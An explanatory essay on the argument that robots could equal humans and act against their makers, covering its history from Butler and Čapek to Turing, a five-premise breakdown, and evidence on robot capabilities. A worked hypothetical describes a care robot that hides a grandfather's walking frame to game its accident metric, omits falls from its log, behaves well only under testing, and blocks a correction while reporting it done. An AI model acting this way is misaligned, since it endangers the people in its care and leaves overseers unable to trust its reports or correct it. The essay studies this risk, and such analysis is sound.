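# Robots that match human abilities and act against their makers' interests: the existential and ethical risks

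## What the argument says and where it came from

The argument that robots could match human abilities and act against their makers' interests is older than the word "robot". According to this argument, engineers may one day build robots that equal people in thought, perception and physical skill. These robots would work without a person directing them, some would pursue ends their makers never intended, and nobody might be able to stop them. In the gravest version, humans go extinct. The milder versions, in which robots cause injuries and injustices, require less to be true.

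The makers of a robot are the people and firms that design, train and build it. They are seldom its owners or the people who are around it every day, and a robot can fail any of these groups without failing the others.

### What a robot is

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under the control of a program. Its sensors (cameras, microphones, force gauges in the fingers, encoders that measure joint angles) send signals about the world and the robot itself to a computer called the controller. The controller uses these signals to compute commands for the actuators, mostly electric motors, which move the robot. The motion changes what the sensors detect next, and the loop repeats many times a second.

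*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), an industry standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". A robot does not need a head or legs under this definition, so a robot vacuum cleaner qualifies. A humanoid robot, which has roughly the body plan of a person so that it can use tools and rooms made for people, is one design among many. An arm that a person steers from a distance (teleoperation) does not qualify because a robot must have some autonomy, and ISO classes it as a "robotic device" instead. ISO has sent a draft fourth edition to its members for comment, and it keeps the same definition.

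ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. The word "intended" matters because ISO wrote its vocabulary for machines that do what they are built to do, while the argument concerns machines that do something else.

For most of the history of industrial robotics, the controller ran a fixed program. To program an arm that welds car doors, for example, an engineer moves it through a sequence of positions and stores them. The controller then replays the sequence by comparing each joint's measured angle with the stored one and driving the motor until the two agree. The arm has no representation of a door, let alone of a worker who has stepped in the way, so factories put such arms inside cages with gates that stop the machine when opened. Although the arm can crush a person, an engineer who wants to know why it moved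 as it did can read the program.

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then put to many uses. When it controls a robot, it takes in camera images, joint readings and a plain-language instruction such as "clear the table", and outputs either movements or a plan of steps for conventional controllers to carry out. It learns to turn these inputs into outputs from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Developers first train a neural network on enormous quantities of text and images, from which it learns regularities about objects such as tables and plates. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, many of them made while people operated the robots remotely. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, to bring its output closer to the recorded examples.

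The robot can attempt a task that nobody programmed, in a kitchen that appears nowhere in its training. But its behaviour there is a generalisation from examples, so if it throws away the post along with the paper napkins, nobody can find the reason in a line of code. Much of the argument's modern force comes from this trade-off, in which robots can handle more situations but their behaviour is harder to explain.

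### Existential and ethical risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could leave people alive, perhaps in comfort, but never again able to decide their own future. A war that killed a hundred million people would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

An ethical risk is a risk that someone will be wronged, even if there is only one victim. A robot may injure, deceive or spy on a person, or do harm for which no human is answerable. If robots had moral status, meaning that their interests mattered morally for the robots' own sake, their makers and owners could also wrong them. Ethical and existential risks overlap, because human extinction through someone's negligence would also be a wrong. The evidence for them differs, because researchers can study past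 injuries and deceptions but have no past human extinctions to study.

### From Butler to Turing

Samuel Butler, an English writer then raising sheep in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. It was a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, signed with the pen name Cellarius. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life and proposes that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He concludes that people are breeding their own successors and every year give machines more of a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will serve the machines as intellect has served humanity.

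Butler's machines succeed humans without rebelling. They feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and they treat people kindly, much as people treat their horses and dogs, because they need people to supply fuel, make repairs and, above all, build new machines. Butler thinks self-reproducing machines are a very remote prospect, but he grants that they may come, since people have an interest in developing them. He then demands that people destroy every machine immediately, and writes that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. His two lasting ideas are that people could lose control of the world through a series of improvements they welcome, and that the machines' need for human labour is a safeguard that may not be permanent.

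Butler says in his preface to *Erewhon* that he rewrote the letter in 1865 and again later. The material took its final form in that novel, published in 1872. The Erewhonians have destroyed their machines, and the narrator translates the treatise that persuaded them, *The Book of the Machines*. The treatise is more careful than the letter. Its fictional author fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, not any machine that already exists. He wants people to check their development while they still can, even if that means destroying some machines he admits are harmless. He observes that one locomotive can respond to another's whistle only through its driver's ears, and he expects that machines will one day hear for themselves. He would not rely on human moral influence to govern such machines, because he doubts that it will ever be safe to trust a machine's moral sense.

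The treatise also suggests that consciousness may be more common than people suppose. Its example is an insect-eating plant that closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain. The author marvels that so unconscious a thing should have "such a keen eye to its own interest". The plant also illustrates a point Butler did not make, that a thing can act effectively for an end whether or not it is conscious.

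The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote in 1920 and that appeared in English in 1923. He based it on the Czech *robota*, forced labour. In the play, a factory on an island makes artificial workers out of synthetic living matter and sells them around the world. The engineer who designed them believed that the best worker is the cheapest, so he left out everything that did not contribute to work, including feelings. A robot costs 150 dollars, runs for three-quarters of a cent an hour and replaces two and a half workmen. Ten years into the story, governments are using robots as soldiers and women have stopped bearing children. Universities petition for a limit on production, but the shareholders refuse, the governments want more robots for their armies, and nobody has the courage to demand a halt. The business manager,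 Busman, remarks that output is controlled by demand, not by the management. Čapek thus added an explanation of why people who can see the danger might go on building, and that explanation has held up better than his account of the robots' revolt.

The revolt begins after Helena Glory, who came to the island to liberate the robots and married the general manager, persuades the physiologist Dr. Gall to change the temperament of a few hundred of them. She wants them to be more human, hoping they will then not hate people. One of these robots, Radius, announces that he wants to be master over people. Robots soon issue a manifesto ordering robots everywhere to kill all mankind, spare the factories and go back to work. The besieged managers disagree about the cause. Gall blames his alteration. Busman points out that only one robot in a million has it, and argues that trouble was bound to follow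 because there were so many robots that they were going to become the stronger party.

The managers' last leverage would have been the manuscript that explains how to make robots, but Helena has burnt it. The robots kill everyone except a builder who cannot reconstruct the formula, and so doom themselves. Butler's safeguard fails here because dependence on people restrains machines only if they take it into account. Čapek seems to have thought the machines received too much attention. According to Seton Hill University's introduction to *R.U.R.*, he told his London critics that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

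Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, brought the idea out of fiction in a 1951 radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He gave it for The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. Turing argued that if intelligent machines were possible, they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's thinking on intelligent machines, notes that he led up to this remark with a more modest worry, that intellectuals would fear for their jobs.

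Turing's contribution was to base the prediction on what a computing machine could do. He gave the machines no motive. A machine may be cleverer than people without ruling them, so his "therefore" needed more argument than he gave. Later writers have mostly addressed that gap. Isaac Asimov had already begun to write stories about robots bound by Three Laws of good conduct, and towards the end of the century Hans Moravec, Kevin Warwick and Bill Joy brought the prospect of robot supremacy to many readers.

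The modern claim concerns misaligned goals, meaning ends that a machine pursues and that its makers did not intend or would reject. A machine "pursues" an end, in this sense, if it selects actions that tend to bring about a certain result and changes its actions when circumstances change, so that it still gets the result. A chess program does this without hating its opponent, and presumably without any experience at all. A robot with a misaligned goal would harm people because the harm helped it reach its goal, or because nothing in the goal counted against harming them. Popular retellings tend to keep only Čapek's revolt, with robots that wake up, resent their servitude and strike back. A sceptic can reasonably reply that nobody has given a reason why a machine built to weld or cook should come to resent anything, but the modern claim does not depend on resentment. Even a proof that machines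 cannot be conscious would not refute it, although such a proof would settle whether anyone could wrong a robot by hurting it.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Robots can match or exceed human thought, perception and physical skill.
2. People will allow them to act without constant human direction.
3. Some of them will pursue ends that conflict with their makers' interests.
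4. The makers will be unable to stop or correct them in time.
5. The conflict could grow until humanity is extinct or permanently without control.

Some of the wording is weaker than it looks. Premise 3 is about some robots, so a very good average record would not refute it. Premise 5 contains the word "could", so the conclusion is only that a risk exists, which leaves its size open. Premise 3 also excludes the familiar danger of a robot that carries out a murderous order from the firm that made it, because the robot has no conflict with its maker and the problem lies with the firm.

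To illustrate each premise, suppose a firm sells a family a humanoid robot to cook, clean and look after a grandfather who is unsteady on his feet. The firm is the maker, the parents are the owners, and the grandfather is the user, who spends the day with the robot.

Under premise 1, the robot can do whatever a very good home help can. It can tell a dropped pan from a person falling by the sound, lift a grown man without bruising him, plan a week's meals, and talk about football while it irons. Under premise 2, the family comes to rely on it. In the first month, the parents approve every purchase by phone, and an employee of the firm watches the difficult jobs through the robot's cameras. By the second year, the parents have stopped approving purchases because it is a nuisance, and the firm has stopped monitoring the jobs because the employee costs money.

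The robot's training brings in Premise 3. The firm wanted a robot that keeps people safe, and it measured safety by the number of accidents in the household log. The training produced a robot that tries to keep that number low. For a long time, this also keeps people safe. Then the robot learns that the grandfather never falls if he never gets up, and it starts to leave his walking frame out of reach, though it bears him no ill will. When he falls anyway, it omits the fall from the log. The firm intended none of this and would reject it if it knew.

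One of the parents notices the walking frame, and the firm prepares a corrected model. Under premise 4, the correction fails. The corrected model would record more accidents, so installing it would work against the present model's goal. The robot behaves perfectly whenever the firm tests it, and it blocks the update but reports it as complete.

Premise 5 extends the same fault beyond a single house. The firm's model runs tens of millions of robots in homes, hospitals and power stations, and in the factories that build more robots. By the time governments try to withdraw the robots, the robots operate most of the systems needed to do so. People either die out or live like the horses and dogs in Butler's letter, well looked after but no longer making any decisions.

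### What each conclusion needs

The existential conclusion depends on every premise. If premise 1 is false, people keep a decisive advantage in something, such as planning or dexterity, and can round up the robots if they decide to. If premise 2 is false, robots need someone's approval for each consequential act, and the conflict comes to light when a person refuses a request. If premise 3 is false, capable, independent robots do what their makers want, which may be dreadful but is a matter of human conduct. If premise 4 is false, the makers can correct the fault in time, as in a product recall. If premise 5 is false, many people might die, but the rest would recover. Humanity could still perish in some other way, perhaps in a war between states that use robots of modest ability, but that would not follow from this argument.

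A little arithmetic shows what follows. The probability that all five premises hold is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on down the list:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

Putting each factor at 80% gives about 33% for the whole, and putting each at 50% gives about 3%. Someone can therefore consistently think every premise more likely than not and the conclusion unlikely. Each factor is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, so premise 4 is about whether makers could stop a robot that already equals them in thought and skill and already works unsupervised. Sceptics commonly overlook this when they base their confidence on how easy it is to unplug a present-day machine.

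The ethical conclusion is that robots may do serious wrong, or may leave people wronged with nobody to answer for it. It requires much less than the existential conclusion. The grandfather is wronged as soon as the robot moves his walking frame, even if the firm can install a correction the following week. This example requires premises 2 and 3 but only a small part of premise 1, since a machine far below human ability could move the frame. Some wrongs do not even require premise 3. In Čapek's first act, the builder Alquist objects that robots will leave every worker in the world unemployed, and his objection assumes robots that are capable, independent and perfectly obedient.

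The possible wrongs against robots depend on a capacity to suffer, which none of the five premises mentions. In the same act, Dr. Gall is fitting the robots with pain nerves because they feel no pain and keep breaking their fingers in the machinery. When Helena asks whether feeling pain will make them happier, he says it will make them less happy but technically more perfect.

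## Whether robots can match human thought, perception and skill

A robot could match people in three senses. It could score as well as they do on a set of test problems. It could do any job a person can do, about as well and at a price someone would pay. Or it could have a mind, so that a robot cook, for example, would understand the recipe and feel the heat of the pan.

These senses are easy to confuse because they go together in people. An examiner who passes a learner driver after forty minutes infers that she can handle thousands of situations that never came up. That inference is usually sound because the examiner knows a lot about what people are like, but similar inferences about machines often fail. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a digest of Stanford University's annual survey of AI, reports that the best models match or outperform people on doctoral-level science questions,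 yet lists telling the time among their weaknesses.

The existential argument depends on what robots can do in the world, and test scores matter only as evidence of that. The argument does not require robots to have minds. A household robot that takes away a grandfather's walking frame does the same harm whether or not it understands what the frame is for. Machines that could plan, write software, repair power lines and handle weapons would be very hard to stop even if they could not cut hair, so the argument does not require robots that can do every job either. Doubts about machine minds therefore bear on the first premise only if some of the work that matters to the argument requires a mind.

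### The case in principle

Most people who think machines could match humans in every sense start from functionalism, which the American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s. On this view, a mental state is defined by the job it does, whatever it is made of. Pain, for example, is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that makes us wince, want it to stop and take care with the injured part. Nerve cells do that job in people, but a state in silicon that did the same job, with the same links to the rest of the mind, would be pain too.

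A thought experiment makes the view more plausible. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in a pianist's brain with a chip that gives the same output as the neuron for every input. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one, until only chips are left. The pianist still plays as well as ever, because no step changed the signals to her fingers. Philosophers disagree about whether she still consciously hears the music, but the first premise requires only that she can play it. The argument assumes only that a machine could reproduce whatever a neuron contributes to behaviour, so one can accept it without accepting functionalism.

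In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer could match human thought. He claimed that mathematicians can recognise truths that no algorithm could establish, and that the brain must therefore use physics that no computer can simulate. Few logicians or neuroscientists have accepted his argument. Even if it is correct, it does not rule out a machine that uses the same physics.

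None of this indicates how large a machine would be necessary. Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, offered an estimate. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who welcomed the prospect of robot successors, had spent years writing programs that let robots see. The calculation in *When will computer hardware* starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its work resembles what those programs do. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program takes about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection. So a computer that did the retina's work would need:

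100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec scaled up:

1,000,000,000 × 100,000 = 100,000,000,000,000 (10¹⁴) instructions a second

The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes a later version in which Moravec compared weights instead. The retina has 0.02 grams of processing circuitry and the brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much, which gives an estimate of 75 trillion instructions a second for the brain. He rounded this up to the same 100 trillion.

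The scaling is the weak step because it assumes that a gram of brain does about as much useful computing as a gram of retina. Nobody knows whether that is true of the tissue used for planning or recognising people. The estimate is also for a program that does the same work as the brain but by different methods. Simulating every neuron and its chemistry could need vastly more computation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods of estimation and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, though he did not rule out figures many orders of magnitude higher or lower.

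Moravec predicted that the hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. By his own crude measure he was roughly right, since a high-end gaming graphics card from 2022 performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. But installing such a card in a robot does not enable it to run a household. If the estimate is anywhere near correct, computing power stopped being the main obstacle some time ago, and researchers still need to find the right programs and the data to train them.

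### Searle, Dreyfus and the living body

The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument against machine minds in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but the man understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle argued that a computer, like the man, handles symbols by their form alone, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

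Many critics replied that the man is only one component, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and notes. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still understand nothing. Others proposed putting the program in a robot, whose cameras and arms would connect its symbols to actual things. Searle answered that the camera signals would reach the man as more symbols. Philosophers still dispute both exchanges, but the first premise can hold whichever side is right, because Searle grants at the outset that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. If some of the characters the man copied out were commands to a robot's arms, he could move a walking frame out of reach without knowing it.

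Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, doubted that machines could match human performance. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human skill rests on bodily know-how that nobody can write down as rules. A carpenter planing a board eases off when she feels the wood catch, without consulting a rule about how hard to press. She also notices what is relevant, such as a knot in the board but not the colour of the bench, because she has a body and purposes and knows the situation. AI researchers at the time were trying to give computers common sense as a long list of facts and rules. Dreyfus pointed out that a machine would need further rules to decide which rules applied, and still more to decide when to apply those.

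That was a powerful criticism of the programs Dreyfus was writing about. Part of it does not apply to foundation models, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Dreyfus had already considered learning of this kind in the introduction to the 1992 edition, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He was more hopeful about neural networks, but he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and had something like a human body. The record since then is mixed. Language models have become good at picking out what is relevant in a conversation or a legal file without having a body, which he would not have expected. But robots still do much worse in unfamiliar surroundings than in familiar ones, which is consistent with his doubts.

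A more radical claim is that intelligence requires a living body. It builds on *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, and Thompson developed it in *Mind in Life* (2007). A bacterium swims towards sugar because it will fall apart without energy. Sugar therefore matters to the bacterium, and on this view all meaning begins in that kind of need. A robot does not have to keep itself in existence from moment to moment, so the view implies that nothing matters to it and it has no mind.

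That may be true, but an autopilot can land an aircraft despite having nothing at stake. To undermine the first premise, defenders of the claim would have to show that some important skill is impossible without life. Their best candidate may be robustness, since animals learn from a handful of trials, heal, and cope with injury in ways that no current robot does. Engineers can build partial substitutes, such as a training penalty for damage to the robot, but experiments will have to show whether these are enough.

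### Why reasoning came before dexterity

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec also described what is now called Moravec's paradox. He observed that it was fairly easy to get a computer to perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, because natural selection has worked on seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract reasoning for only a small fraction of that time. The older skills feel effortless because the brain performs them so well and unconsciously. People are much worse at newer skills such as long division, so it is easier for a machine to match them.

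The history of foundation models suggests a second explanation, compatible with Moravec's. Developers could train language models on the vast amount of text people had already written for other reasons. There is no comparable record of what hands do and feel. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest in which programs control a simulated two-armed robot as it does household jobs, gives entrants 20,000 recordings of people doing the jobs by teleoperation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 1,950 hours, roughly the time a person spends awake in four months.

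Practice is also easier in mathematics and programming. A computer can check a proof or run a piece of code thousands of times a day, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences. When a robot drops a jar, someone has to clean up and put out another one. Simulators help, but they only roughly reproduce how objects such as a wet sponge behave.

The gap between reasoning and dexterity could narrow quickly if a shortage of data is the main cause and someone finds an inexpensive way to give robots physical experience. Progress should be slower if Moravec's explanation matters more, because the problem itself is harder.

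### Test scores and forecasts

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation designs tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the player enters a series of small games without instructions and must work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI model at the time of release scored 0.5%. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two results from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to the model and returns its moves, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

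The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair basis for comparing models and does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. But the higher figure may be more informative about the first premise, since anyone who put a model in charge of a robot would presumably give it the best supporting software available. The greater limitation is that the games are played on a screen, pause until the player moves and have a definite solution.

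METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task they can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warns that it has too few long tasks to measure reliably beyond that point. A model that fails half the time is also unfit for many jobs, and METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which real work often lacks.

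Experts' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive differ widely, partly because they define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked about AI that would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, the median in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second definition requires physical skill, because the system must be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

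The Metaculus crowd expects a system that can work with its hands about 18 years before the experts expect one that only has to do office work. Different definitions cannot explain all of that difference. Metaculus attracts people who are interested in AI and may be inclined to expect it soon. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Neither group has a checkable record of predicting human-level AI, so the dates are best read as a sign of how uncertain informed people are.

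### A race and a robot dog

A robot from the phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing in 2026, finishing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The human world record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. The winner of the first race, in 2025, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, and only 6 of the 21 robots in that race finished.

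The winning robot, Lightning, found its own way along the course, but about 60% of the robots ran under remote control. One of those, also from Honor, had the fastest time, 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but lost the title because the scoring rules favoured autonomous runners. People also helped Lightning back onto its feet after it hit a barricade near the end and fell, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). More than 70 teams had taken part in a full rehearsal that included route navigation, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* mentions a support vehicle driving beside one of the robots. Humanoid.guide's *Honor's Lightning wins Beijing half marathon robot race in China* describes the event as pre-mapped but gives no details.

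The race shows that motors, cooling and balance control have improved very fast, and that Moravec's paradox need not hold for running along a road. But this kind of running involves almost no handling of objects and few decisions. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the result reflects Chinese skill in manufacturing robot hardware more than any scientific advance.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether an AI model could help non-roboticists control an unfamiliar robot. The company randomly split eight of its researchers into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot that it had to get to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to it, read its sensors and write a program to steer it. Finally, they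 had to program it to find and fetch the ball on its own.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its greatest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The team without Claude believed some wrong information online, gave up on the easiest method and was still stuck at lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. However, once it had a video feed, it was quicker to write a steering program than the team with Claude. By the end of the day, the Claude team's robot could find the ball and push it around, but neither team's robot could fetch it autonomously.

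Anthropic acknowledges that a test of two teams on a single day cannot establish much. Its employees also use Claude daily, so those working without it may have been at an unusual disadvantage. Claude wrote code for people to use and did not control the robot itself. Anthropic expected that to change, reasoning that models can often soon do alone what they first help people do. It has since worked with the firm Andon Labs to test whether models can fly a drone.

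The BEHAVIOR contest provides some evidence for that expectation. Larchenko and colleagues had trained a foundation model on the contest's recordings, but for 14 tasks they instead had GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot, using tools for looking and moving. Astra met an average of 64% of the goal conditions, compared with 11% for the trained model. The comparison favours Astra, because the team chose tasks on which it had already done better in trials and let it practise on other versions of them beforehand. Still, Astra did better than a model built specifically to control that robot, which OpenAI had not designed Astra to do.

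### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argues that most companies' current methods will not give robots skilled hands. Brooks, who has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over human manual work within decades. He has a commercial interest, which he discloses, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

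Brooks begins with the successes of machine learning in recognising speech, labelling images and producing language. He argues that each of these systems relied on earlier technology for capturing the right signals, although enthusiasts often describe them as learning everything from raw data. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Cameras and image formats preserve the arrangement of points that the eye uses, and writing had already divided language into symbols. There is no such tradition for touch, and people have never had a way to record a touch, send it to someone else and play it back.

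Yet dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including some 1,000 at each fingertip, and muscles and tendons also sense force. Brooks describes videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long. Companies such as Figure and Tesla have said they will train humanoids largely on video of people at work, but video does not record force. Brooks concludes that these companies are collecting the wrong data, and that a profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

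One reply to Brooks is that the woman in his example did light the match, if slowly, using her eyes and the remaining feeling in her hand, and a slow robot can still be useful if it works all night. There is also some evidence from a test that Brooks endorsed, a "robot Olympics" proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson. It consists of chores that an eight-year-old can manage, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. The company Physical Intelligence attempted many of them. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a task-by-task review of robot abilities, Rivière and Denain (2026) report an average success rate of around 52%, in most cases after less than nine hours of training data for the particular task. One robot turned a key in a lock, which Holson had thought extremely hard without a sense of force. But it took about five times as long as a person, and the company did not show it opening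 any other lock. These results do not refute Brooks's main point, because he expects robots to learn single tricks that do not carry over to the next task.

Other developers are trying to give robots a sense of touch. Brooks praises academic work on collecting touch data, including a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attaches a touch-sensitive robot hand to a glove worn by a person. AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, has announced a hand that it says can sense touch over its entire surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). Even with such a hand, someone must still record thousands of hours of touch data and work out which parts of the signal matter. If Brooks is right, the flaw he has identified is only in one method of training robots with present-day hands. He expects there to be plenty of humanoids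 within fifteen years, although he thinks they won't look like people or today's machines.

### Household work

Robots are already reliable in places that people have arranged to suit them. In their review, Rivière and Denain found that some robots pick goods in warehouses with a success rate above 99%, and others deliver food in several cities. Among household tasks, folding laundry and tidying are the closest to practical use, and robots have done both in houses they had not encountered in training. No robot had attempted a complete recipe such as a pasta dish. Across the tasks in the review, robots were typically three to ten times slower than people.

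According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), robots succeed at only 12% of "real household tasks", but this widely repeated statistic probably comes from simulated tasks. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* links it to the BEHAVIOR benchmark, which runs in a simulator and on which the best team completed 12.4% of tasks in full. The figure is also out of date. Larchenko and colleagues completed 27.3% of tasks in the 2026 contest and came ninth. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives 11.2% for their winning entry the year before. The 2026 contest had twice as many tasks and stricter time limits, and part of the improvement came from Astra. In both years, the programs were trained on recordings of people steering the robot but competed without human control.

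Even the 27.3% result came from familiar tasks, since entrants receive 200 recordings of each task. Success tends to fall when conditions change. *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, compared four robot models in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and all four did worse in the unfamiliar ones. It reports a fall from 53.9% to 34.3% for a model built by the benchmark's own developers.

The most independent recent figure comes from RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks whose maintainer re-tested a competitor's system. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports that the system succeeded in 23.6% of attempts, with 30 attempts at each of 50 tasks. The system moved an object from the sink to the counter 97% of the time, but turned off the stove only 13% of the time. It never managed to fetch toasted bread or to arrange tea, and the benchmark classes the tea task as an unseen type. Other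 systems may do better.

Small error rates add up over long jobs. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a twenty-step job only about 36% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. Raising the success rate for each step to 99% would raise the completion rate to about 82%. A modest improvement in basic skill can therefore produce a sudden rise in the number of finished jobs, so low completion rates today are weak evidence that high ones are far away.

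### Humanoids in use

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total to over 38,000, according to the latest count by the market analysts Counterpoint Research, reported in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). By comparison, China produced 556,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. An economy without human workers would need vastly more humanoids than manufacturers have built so far.

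Even the number of humanoid robots shipped is uncertain. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at over 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares this with a rival firm's estimate of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The counts differ partly because companies define humanoids differently. AgiBot, the largest seller, includes robots with a human-like torso on wheels, but its competitor Unitree objects that a robot without legs is not a humanoid, as El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports.

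Most of these machines do little of the work the first premise is about. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year, 34% went to entertainment and shows, 27% to research and the production of training data, 19% to guiding visitors in public places, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. The rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, classifies the uses differently. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that the firm assigns more than 70% to "industrial and commercial applications", a category broad enough to include robots that greet shoppers.

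Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in the third quarter to parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot alone is due to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Factories and warehouses are still testing humanoids. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claims that its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, which would be a serious counterexample to Brooks if outsiders confirmed it. But the founder of UBTech, another leading robot maker, has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

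## What it means for a robot to act independently

According to the second premise, people will let capable robots act without constant human direction. "Independent" here can mean that a robot carries out a task without supervision, chooses the means to a goal that someone has given it, or changes the goal itself.

A machine can have some of these abilities without others. A washing machine runs unsupervised for an hour, but its maker set every step in advance. A chess program finds moves that its programmers never thought of, even while its owner watches each one. But it cannot notice that its opponent looks tired and decide to play for a draw. In this section, a machine "decides" something if its program's output settles the matter and no person has already settled it.

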